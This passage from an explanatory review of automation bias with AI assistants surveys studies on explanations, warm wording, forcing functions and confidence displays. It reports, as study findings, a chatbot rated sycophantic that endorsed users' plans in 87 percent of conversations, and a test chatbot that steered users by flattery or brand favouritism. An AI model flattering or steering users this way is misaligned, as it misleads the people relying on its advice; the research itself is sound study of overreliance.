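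*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports the same pattern as *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search*. In its experiment, 80 online workers checked factual claims. Those who read an LLM's explanations were faster than those who used a search engine and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong.

Spatharioti and colleagues then tested whether people would check more if the tool marked its doubtful measurements. All 120 participants in this follow-up used a tool built on GPT-3, which assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces. For one group, the researchers colored measurements red if their probability was 50 percent or less and green if it was higher. A second group saw only the red, and a third saw no colors. On the last of three choices, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong measurement with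 a low probability.

Without colors, only 26 percent of people chose the right car, which is worse than guessing, because the mistake favored the wrong one. With red alone, 53 percent chose correctly, and with both colors, 58 percent did. The colors helped mainly by prompting people to make another query. Among people who began by asking for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 in the colored groups asked a useful follow-up on the last choice, up from 5 of 24 on the choice before. In the group without colors, 2 of 19 did so both times.

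The follow-up queries were unusually helpful because the researchers had given the tool the correct measurements for every query after the first, whereas an ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake. Still, the result suggests that many people accepted the wrong figure because nothing in the answer made it look doubtful, rather than because they were unwilling to check. An earlier tool that gives a bare recommendation also gives users no reason to doubt a wrong answer.

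### Fluent wording

If fluent text is especially persuasive, people should follow wrong advice more often when it comes with written reasons than with another kind of explanation. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 85 doctors and medical students, who each read 80 chest X-rays. An AI system suggested one finding per image and was right 70 percent of the time. It gave no explanation for a quarter of the images. For the rest, it gave a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, a written explanation, or both. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same classifier made all the suggestions.

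Written explanations led to significant overreliance, and adding the heat map reduced it. This is good evidence that the form of an explanation matters even when the advice comes from the same classifier. It is weaker evidence about fluency, because the text and the heat map also differed in content. The model had learned from radiologists' reports, so its explanations described details such as the location and size of a finding, which a heat map conveys only roughly or not at all. To isolate fluency, researchers would have to give one group polished sentences and another the same facts as a bare list.

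### Warmth and human advisers

Unlike a cockpit alarm, a chatbot can also be friendly. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and showed each person three right and three wrong answers from a chatbot. About half the participants saw neutral answers. The rest saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to keep helping.

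Participants had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer when the chatbot was warm, a difference that was only narrowly significant (p = 0.03). The odds of agreeing with a right answer rose by nearly as much, though this increase just missed significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It did not significantly reduce accuracy on the questions where the chatbot was wrong. This could be because each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

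People may also trust an AI adviser more without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and as more sycophantic, or inclined to tell them what they wanted to hear. ChatGPT endorsed the person's plan in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers.

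Average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was significant, although the data are also compatible with a modest effect. When they named an amount, ChatGPT and the human advisers both suggested about £36 on average. An adviser who mostly agrees with people gives them little reason to change their minds, so the lack of a significant effect doesn't show that people would resist bad advice. There was also no right answer, so the study couldn't test whether people follow an adviser's errors.

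### Clarifying questions

Some assistants ask about a user's preferences before they answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how this affected 180 people making everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a dinner. Each person got three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement that was still on the screen. For example, one plan had a smart lock arriving in two weeks when the deadline was one week. Half the participants first answered two questions from the assistant.

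Those who answered questions reviewed the recommendation for 55 seconds on average, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52 percent of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39 percent for the others, but they also accepted more of the sound ones, 76 percent compared with 61 percent. The gap between the acceptance rates for sound and faulty recommendations was about the same in both groups, at 24 and 22 points, so the questions made people accept more recommendations but apparently didn't make them worse at telling sound ones from faulty ones.

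Part of this is sensible. The assistant used people's answers to tailor its recommendation and picked at random between the options when it hadn't asked, so people who had answered questions had less reason to change the recommendation to suit their tastes. More worryingly, people who answered questions accepted 60 percent of the recommendations with an error on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 percent of those with an error elsewhere. Someone who has just told an assistant that they want to install a lock themselves, and sees this in the plan, may not notice that the lock will arrive late.

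Like generative assistants, symptom apps ask users clarifying questions. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether questions from such an app have the same effect.

### Uneven ability across tasks

Generative assistants can fail at easy tasks while succeeding at difficult ones, which might make it harder for users to learn when to be careful. Anthis and colleagues expected people to react more strongly to failures on easy tasks than on hard ones, as earlier studies of predictive software had found. In their experiment with 577 people, bids to use the tool fell as its errors increased. But bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

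This result may be reassuring, since people did not abandon a useful tool over mistakes that looked silly. But it is worrying if they did not take a failure on an easy task as a warning that the tool was unpredictable. The experiment measured what people would pay to use the tool, not whether they caught its errors, so it doesn't show whether uneven ability increases automation bias.

Yazan and colleagues found some evidence that people try to guess where a chatbot will fail, but not very accurately. Participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot agreed with it much less, whether its answer was right or wrong. But they rated each question's difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already decided the chatbot was wrong.

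### The lack of an independent instrument

Chatbot users often have nothing as reliable to check answers against as the infallible gauges in Skitka's simulation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, states that users defer more to an output when it is harder to check independently. If that is true, chatbots should cause more automation bias on tasks where their answers are hard to check, and perhaps less where a user can test the answer in seconds, as with a short piece of code.

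The search experiments fit this explanation and the one about fluent wording equally well. The LLM's answer replaced the links, so people got more fluent text and also stopped seeing the sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when an LLM supplied sources, which suggests that the missing sources account for at least part of the problem.

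But an instrument helps only if it is accurate and people use it. Yazan and colleagues put a web search button next to the chatbot and recorded which pages people opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, so checking seemed to depend more on the person than on the question. People who opened more of these websites were not significantly more accurate. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so the web was a much less reliable check than Skitka's gauges.

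People may not use even a reliable source if reading it takes work. In a pilot for the study of clarifying questions, 21 people each saw one recommendation that broke a stated requirement and one that contradicted a linked source. Six identified the broken requirement, which they could find by rereading the instructions on the screen, but only one identified the contradiction.

### As errors become rare

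Each new generation of assistants tends to make fewer mistakes on a given task. Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment and Parasuraman and Manzey's attention model both suggest that this may make each remaining mistake harder to catch.

It is plausible that this happens with generative assistants, but it is untested. Shaw and Nave, Qazi and colleagues, and Dratsch and colleagues all planted errors in roughly a quarter to a half of their cases. A test with realistically rare errors would be expensive. If an assistant errs once in 200 answers and each participant does 20 tasks, only about one participant in ten will see an error, so researchers would need 1,000 people to observe about 100 errors.

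People might also miss a larger share of errors without becoming less watchful. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions from an earlier collection that chatbots had answered badly, but newer models got most of them right, so the researchers had to write harder ones. If better models fail mainly on questions where the evidence is confusing, even careful users will miss more of the failures. A study of how the rarity of errors affects users would therefore have to use the same mistakes at every error rate.

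Total harm can fall even if people catch a smaller share of the errors:

Errors that mislead the user, per answer = error rate × share of errors the user misses

Suppose an assistant is wrong in 10 percent of its answers and users miss 40 percent of those errors. It then misleads them in 4 of every 100 answers. If a better model is wrong in 1 percent of its answers and users miss 90 percent of those errors, it misleads them in 0.9 of every 100. Even if users missed every error, a model with an error rate below 4 percent would mislead them less often per answer than the first assistant.

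The calculation covers only single answers, but people may also change how often they use the assistant and what they use it for. If they ask the better model five times as many questions, it will mislead them 4.5 times for every 4 times the old one did. They may also trust it with decisions they would never have given the old model, such as which medicine to take, where one missed error can do more harm than many errors in a shopping list.

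## Does deciding before seeing the advice help?

A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes users think before accepting an aid's advice. One kind asks them for their own answer before showing the advice. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor might work through a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis or explicitly rule out an alternative. The old rule that radiologists search a mammogram before looking at the computer's marks has the same purpose. Such steps can make people follow wrong advice less often, but there is little evidence that they raise overall accuracy. They are also hard to apply when the user wants an assistant to write something.

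### What a first answer can do

Deciding first gives the user an answer to compare with the advice. Suppose a person gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, an aid gets 90 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 questions, including 7 of the 10 that the aid gets wrong. By rechecking only those 34, the person has a chance to catch most of the aid's errors while reviewing about a third of the questions. They will miss the other 3 errors because they made the same mistakes.

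However, the aid is right in 27 of the 34 disagreements. Someone who always sided with it would get 90 questions right, while someone who sided with it in a random half of the disagreements would get 80. Answering first therefore improves on always siding with the aid only if a second look helps the person work out which answer is right.

People who decide first may defend their answer instead of reconsidering it. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's advice on triaging patients more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own judgment. If both are wrong, agreement can make the person more confident in the mistake. This may have happened to the hospital residents who misread an electrocardiogram, saw the computer make the same error and became more likely to recommend a procedure. De Brito Duarte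 and Campos, in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, warn that forcing functions may reduce some biases but worsen others.

Answering first also takes time, and people in a hurry may enter anything to get to the advice. Even a considered first answer doesn't fully protect against automation bias. The GPs in Goddard's study, the clinicians in Friedman's and the pathology experts in Rosbach's all answered before they saw the advice, and they still gave up a right answer in 5 to 7 percent of cases. None of these studies had a group that saw the advice from the start, so they can't show whether answering first made this less common.

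### An experiment with three forcing designs

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forcing functions with 199 Americans recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing an ingredient already low in carbohydrate.

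The researchers compared three forcing designs:

- **Answer first.** People made both choices, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- **Wait.** People saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Ask for it.** The advice appeared only if people clicked a button.

In two other versions, people saw the advice and its explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. A final version had no AI. The table combines the three forcing designs and the two versions with immediate advice.

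| Result | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrate when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the main source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Made the best choice of both ingredients, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Wrong advice lowered the share of people who found the main source by 41 percentage points when it appeared immediately and by 22 points with a forcing design. The forcing designs therefore almost halved the harm from wrong advice, but they did not significantly change accuracy across all the questions.

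This is probably because people also rejected more good advice. The figures in the table imply that when the AI was right, people found the main source about 72 percent of the time with immediate advice and 67 percent with forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 points on the rest, and these effects nearly cancel out. At these rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any AI that was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide, because the 5-point loss could be due to chance.

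The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds. All three may have helped simply by giving people time to study the plate before they saw the advice.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the dislike was mild on average. On a five-point scale for complexity, people rated the forcing designs 2.95 and immediate advice 2.64. Their ratings of trust, difficulty and wanting to use the system often did not differ significantly between the two.

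The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. People who did better on the questions with wrong advice tended to trust and like the system less. Irritation could explain this, but so could noticing the AI's mistakes, since someone who sees that the AI has overlooked a heap of rice has good reason to trust it less.

Buçinca and colleagues also examined who benefited by splitting participants into two halves by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the main source from 8 to 29 percent in the higher-scoring half and from 9 to 26 percent in the lower-scoring half. The share who got both ingredients right rose from 2 to 11 percent in the higher-scoring half, but only from 3 to 6 percent in the lower-scoring half, an increase that could be due to chance.

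They conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think hard, and could widen the gap between them and others. The worry is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. The gains in finding the main source were similar, at 21 and 17 points, and a significant result in one group but not the other doesn't show that the two groups differ. The people who enjoy thinking were also the ones who disliked the forcing designs. Their average trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56, while trust in the other half stayed at 3.93.

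### Where forcing failed

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) describes a later experiment by Vejandla's team in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence with advice from a biased AI. Three forcing interventions did not reduce the bias in people's decisions, particularly among those with a low need for cognition.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Participants could in principle have avoided this bias by deciding before they saw the advice and keeping their first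 answer.

People may not keep their first answer, however, if nothing in the case shows that the advice is wrong. Buçinca's participants could look at the plate again and see the rice. A recommendation to call the police may seem reasonable for any one patient, and the bias is visible only when someone compares many patients. Thinking more about a single case may therefore do little good. This could explain why forcing worked in one experiment and failed in the other, but it is a guess, because the experiments also differed in their tasks and in what they measured.

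Changing the advice worked better in the emergency experiment. When the system only flagged a feature of the case, without recommending what to do, people's decisions stayed unbiased. Such a flag leaves the decision to the user, which is part of what answering first is meant to do, and it does not add a step.

### Doctors who go before or after a language model

Everett and colleagues' trial of a customized GPT is the most direct test of whether it helps to decide before seeing a generative assistant's advice. Physicians who gave their own diagnoses first scored 82 percent, and those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent. The three-point difference may well be due to chance in a trial of this size, but it is no evidence that answering first made the final answers more accurate.

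This is less surprising given that the AI alone did much better than physicians working without it. When an aid outperforms its users, a step that makes them more attached to their own answers can cause as many errors as it prevents. The system also compared its diagnoses with the physician's, which may have given both groups much of the benefit of making the comparison themselves.

Reliance on the AI is harder to compare than accuracy between physicians who answered before seeing its analysis and those who saw it first. Some who answered first did worse after seeing the analysis. Those who saw it first gave no earlier answer, so nobody can count how often the analysis led them away from a correct one. To find out whether answering first prevents such errors, researchers would have to give both groups the same wrong advice and compare their final answers.

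### When the user wants the assistant to do the writing

A radiologist can record "recall" or "no recall" in a moment, and the computer's answer takes the same form, so if the two differ, one of them is wrong.

People usually ask an assistant for a report to avoid writing it themselves. Suppose writing the report would take three hours, while reading and correcting the assistant's draft takes 40 minutes. If the user writes a version first, using the assistant adds 40 minutes instead of saving 2 hours and 20 minutes. Comparing the two versions would also be less informative. Two good reports can differ in almost every sentence, so a difference between them is not evidence of an error.

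A less demanding approach is to let the assistant do the work and then make the user think about it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 adults in Britain and the United States, who reviewed AI-written work on five tasks, such as analyzing product reviews and reorganizing the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, GPT-4o had written a step-by-step plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps.

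Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready the work was for use. One group then chose a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers used to judge who had noticed the error.

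| Outcome | Assumption questions compared with what-if questions | Assumption questions compared with no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted work with an error | Less often (V = 0.19) | No significant difference |
| Judged correctly whether the work had an error | More often (V = 0.12) | No significant difference |
| Changed their rating of the work | More often (V = 0.12) | More often (V = 0.12) |

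V is Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. If two equal-sized groups accepted about half of the faulty work overall, a V of 0.19 would mean that their acceptance rates differed by about 19 percentage points.

Assumption questions did better than what-if questions, but Ghosh and colleagues did not show that assumption questions reduced overreliance compared with no questions. Answering both kinds made no significant difference either. How often people rejected sound work also did not differ significantly.

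Even the advantage of assumption questions over what-if questions is uncertain. The reported statistics imply that the tests treated each person's answers on different tasks as if they came from different people, which makes a chance difference look more reliable than it is. Ghosh and colleagues also ran a model that accounted for each person giving several answers, and it ranked the groups in the opposite order. It estimated accuracy at 33 percent with assumption questions, 52 percent with no questions and 58 percent with what-if questions.

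Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the model as consistent with their main results. It would be consistent if it had mistakenly counted wrong judgments as right. That mistake would also explain why the model shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, while the simple averages show them doing worse. This seems the most likely explanation, but confirming it would require checking the data.

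If assumption questions do work better, this may be because they send the reader back to the instructions and the source. In separate interviews, Ghosh and colleagues watched 12 people try the different questions. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, this person went back to a step in the plan and saw that the AI had assumed it had information that the source did not contain.

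A reader can more easily answer a what-if question without finding the error. They can explain why a step matters without asking whether it is right, and they can't select a step that is missing from the plan. Some interviewees also found these questions tiring, and one called them "more mental work than I expected".

The wording of the questions may matter as much as the kind of thinking they call for. GPT-4o wrote possible assumptions for each step, so people saw specific suggestions about what might be wrong, while the what-if questions came from a general template. A fairer comparison would make both equally specific.

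Users' helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly between what-if questions and assumption questions, although Ghosh and colleagues write that users found what-if questions more helpful. In the interviews, six people preferred assumption questions and four preferred what-if questions. The group that answered both kinds rated their questions as more helpful than either of the other groups did, yet they did not accept faulty work significantly less often. People may take the effort of answering more questions as a sign that they have checked more thoroughly.

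### Other partial substitutes

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings with 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The chatbot steered them toward particular choices, for instance by flattering them or favoring a brand. People followed its steering in 71.7 percent of decisions without warnings, 53.7 percent with warnings at the moment of steering, and 63.0 percent when they also had to write a reply to each warning before continuing.

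The written reply therefore had no detectable benefit. With only about 30 people in each group, the difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the reply made things worse. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing the reply may have distracted people from the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention.

Welzel and Vincent built a writing editor that shows users how closely their draft resembles an AI assistant's text but leaves them free to use or ignore that text. Writers paste in any AI output they have consulted, and bars beside the draft rise as the draft becomes more like it. Four students tried the editor while writing three paragraphs on a topic of their choice. One saw a bar jump after pasting in a passage, and another kept trying to bring the bars down. A third concluded from the bars that they could rely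 on the AI more.

These reactions suggest the bars made the students more aware of what they had borrowed. But nobody wrote without the bars for comparison, and Welzel and Vincent did not measure whether the students caught any errors. A student could also lower the bars by rewording a false claim without correcting it. The editor seems better suited to a student who wants to keep an essay in their own words than to someone who needs to know whether a report is true.

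Designers can also hold back part of the assistant's work. Bo and colleagues tested LLM advice with the final answer hidden. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people suggested solutions with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one that they had to complete. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If so, having the material to check an answer helped people more than having to work out part of the explanation.

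Ghosh and colleagues describe an experiment by Kazemitabaar's team in which beginning programmers had to reason through a program step by step before seeing the AI's version. This kept them more engaged than the other techniques the team tried. The extra time helps beginners because they are there to learn, but a professional who only wants a working program has less reason to accept it.

Users can also write down a small part of the answer in advance. A lawyer could list the witnesses that a summary of a trial transcript should mention before reading it, and a developer could write down what a program should produce for a few inputs before asking for it. These notes take minutes, and unlike a complete first draft, they can be compared with the result item by item. They should be especially useful against omission errors, since a reader is unlikely to notice a missing witness without a prompt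 to look for one. None of the experiments described here tested such notes, and a user who doesn't know the subject may not know what to put in them.

Requiring any of these steps for every answer would waste time when an assistant is usually right, and people would probably start to rush through them. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. That would reduce delay and annoyance, but the system would have to predict which cases those are. If it relied on the assistant's own uncertainty, it would skip the step when the assistant was confident but wrong.

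## Does showing confidence or uncertainty help?

A confidence display shows how likely an aid's advice is to be right, so that users can check the doubtful answers and save time on the rest. It reduces automation bias only if confidence is lower when the aid is wrong and users check more when it is low. Generative assistants' confidence scores often predict errors poorly, but people still follow fewer wrong answers when an assistant expresses doubt.

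### What makes a confidence score useful

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, showing 95 percent confidence on 60 of them and 60 percent on the other 40. If 57 of the 60 and 24 of the 40 are right, the scores are calibrated, meaning they match how often the answers are right. Of the assistant's 19 mistakes, 16 are among the 40 low-confidence answers, so a user who checks only those 40 could catch most of the mistakes.

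Now suppose that only 45 of the 60 high-confidence answers are right. There are 31 mistakes, and a user who checks the same 40 answers can still catch only 16. *Expected calibration error* (ECE), which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes as the most common measure of such mismatches, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Here it is

ECE = 0.6 × |0.95 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.12

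An assistant can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't help users spot wrong answers. One that gets 81 of 100 questions right and always shows 81 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from the scores which 19 answers are wrong. Researchers therefore also use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value of 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

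### Confidence displays on earlier aids

Experiments with earlier systems were mostly encouraging. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes one by Bansal's team, in which people were better at answering questions and judging the sentiment of a text when they saw the AI's confidence as a number. In another, by Prabhudesai's team, people estimated the value of houses using a chart of dots showing the system's uncertainty. The chart slowed them down and made them think more analytically.

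Radensky's team varied the accuracy of a music recommender's confidence signals. Accurate signals increased trust the most without encouraging overreliance, though people may still have relied on the system too little.

When a classifier labels a film review positive or negative, its confidence score refers to that one label. A chatbot's answer may contain ten claims, and a single score for the whole answer can't show which of them is doubtful.

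### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word, and then selecting one. Developers can use these probabilities as a measure of confidence. But a word can have a low probability just because there are several good ways to phrase the sentence, and a common misconception can have a high one.

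Developers can also prompt the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "probably". Or they can give the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability of the reply "true". They can also ask the model the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree, or compare the answers of several models. These last two methods take more computing than a single answer.

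*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) compared three sources of confidence for GPT-4o on three sets of claims. It measured agreement by how consistent the model's judgments were under different assumptions. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Source of confidence | SciFact | FeLMWk | HoVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
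| Word probabilities | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Consistency | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Consistency did best on all three sets, but it was still off by an average of 17 to 30 percentage points. Agreement among repeated answers also did better in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), which tested Llama-3.3-70B on questions about tables. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with only 0.52 to 0.57 for the model's stated confidence and its judgments of its own answers.

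A model's repeated answers to a hard question can agree and still be wrong, because the model can make the same mistake every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed tests in which 53 people in a graduate computing course put each question to a model 50 times. On graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77 percent of the tests. The majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those tests. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate overall but less consistent, and when its answers agreed this strongly, they were wrong 36 percent of the time.

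A user who checks an answer with a different company's model may get the same wrong answer. In an exploratory comparison, Ding found that the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement between two independent experts.

The phrases a model uses to express confidence may also lack a stable meaning. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, such as "I think", they measured the average consistency of a model's repeated answers when it used that phrase, then used this average to predict the model's consistency in other sentences with the same phrase. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on the same kind of task and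 by 0.26 on other tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

For most models, the ranking of phrases by consistency was similar across tasks, but often mainly because sentences without a hedge ranked highest. Without that category, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A user may therefore learn something from whether such a model hedges, but little from whether it uses "probably" or "perhaps". Liu and Cohan measured consistency rather than truth, so a phrase with high consistency could still accompany a repeated mistake.

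Training can improve calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates a score that combines agreement with stated confidence. A training method reduced the score's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar kinds of task and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones. The error remained higher on unfamiliar tasks, where users may need the score most.

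Many of these tests used models that companies have since replaced. Newer models may be better calibrated, but greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a radiology test that deducts points for confident mistakes but not for "I don't know". Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best on the score that took confidence into account.

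### What people think the number means

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users about displays such as "85% confident". Some took the number to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, and so saw no need to check it again. For this person, the display could increase automation bias.

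Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot correctly or incorrectly answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Participants shown a high-confidence display rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those shown a low-confidence display. Whether the answer was right changed the ratings by about the same amount.

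People's ratings of accuracy did not differ significantly whether the chatbot showed its confidence as a percentage (85% or 30%) or as a label ("high" or "low"), although they initially trusted it slightly more with the labels. However, each person rated only one screenshot and had no decision to make. Someone who rates a low-confidence answer fairly highly might still look it up before taking the drug.

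### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a hidden answer

Bo and colleagues tested three ways of making people more careful with advice from GPT-4o. They recruited 400 Americans online and analyzed data from 397. Each person answered two difficult law-school admission questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars, first alone and then after seeing the advice. Accurate answers earned a small bonus.

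One group saw plain advice with an explanation. The others saw one of these versions:

- **Disclaimer.** The same reminder to verify the information followed every piece of advice.
- **Highlighting.** Words with a probability below about 37 percent appeared in red, and those below about 61 percent in pink.
- **Hidden answer.** The advice gave the reasoning but left out the recommended option or the final calculation.

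Only the highlighting depended on the model's confidence. The table shows RAIR (helpful advice followed), RSR (unhelpful advice rejected) and the ratio of helpful to unhelpful advice followed. An asterisk marks a significant difference from plain advice. For the jars, an answer counts as following the advice if it moved more than halfway toward it.

| Version | Logic: RAIR | Logic: RSR | Logic: ratio | Jars: RAIR | Jars: RSR | Jars: ratio |
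|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.32 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62* | 0.74 | 0.47 | 1.38 |
| Highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62* | 1.35 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.37 |
| Hidden answer | 0.58 | 0.63* | 1.54 | 0.45 | 0.55* | 1.01 |

On the logic questions, people rejected wrong advice more often with all three versions, although the result for the disclaimer was borderline (p = 0.05). They also followed right advice less often with highlighting or hidden answers, but these drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions.

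That result is fragile. Its p-value was 0.04, but a standard correction for testing three versions would require a value below about 0.017. Bo and colleagues compared each version only with plain advice, so they did not show that the disclaimer worked better than the other two, and the hidden answer produced almost as high a ratio. The task had only two questions, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

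The disclaimer was the same every time, so it couldn't show people which answers were wrong. If it helped, it may have done so by prompting them to reread the question and test the argument. That would help less with a question about a jar than with a logic puzzle, because people could only look at the same photographs of the jar again. Each person saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore one they see constantly.

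In the jar task, hiding the answer led people to reject more bad estimates but also to use far fewer good ones. The published table gives a p-value of 0.17 for the fall in RAIR from 0.80 to 0.45. This may be a misprint, because when any move toward the advice counts as following it, a smaller fall, from 0.91 to 0.67, has a p-value below 0.001. No version significantly improved the ratio, regardless of how far people had to move toward the advice to count as following it.

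The highlighted words in Bo and colleagues' experiment may have been a poor guide to mistakes. The researchers prepared both right and wrong advice for each question. A word's probability depends on the text before it, so in an argument for option A, later words can be highly predictable even if A is wrong. By contrast, the colored text in Spatharioti and colleagues' search experiment often marked the measurement that was wrong.

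People who saw highlighting rated the advice less accurate and less helpful than those who saw plain advice, and felt it gave them less confidence. On the logic questions, their confidence in their answers rose more when they were wrong to follow or reject the advice than when they were right to. With the disclaimer, people who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was wrong, as they should. The disclaimer added little time, while the hidden answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the jar advice relative to their first estimate.

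Everyone in the experiment answered before seeing the advice, so the effects could be different for people who turn to a chatbot first.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot's wording can also convey uncertainty. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of this on 404 Americans, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong.

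For two of the groups, the researchers added a hedge to half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but"). They placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was right.

| Result | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
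| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 89% | 90% | 89% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 65% | 33% | 48% | 40% |
| Correct overall | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |

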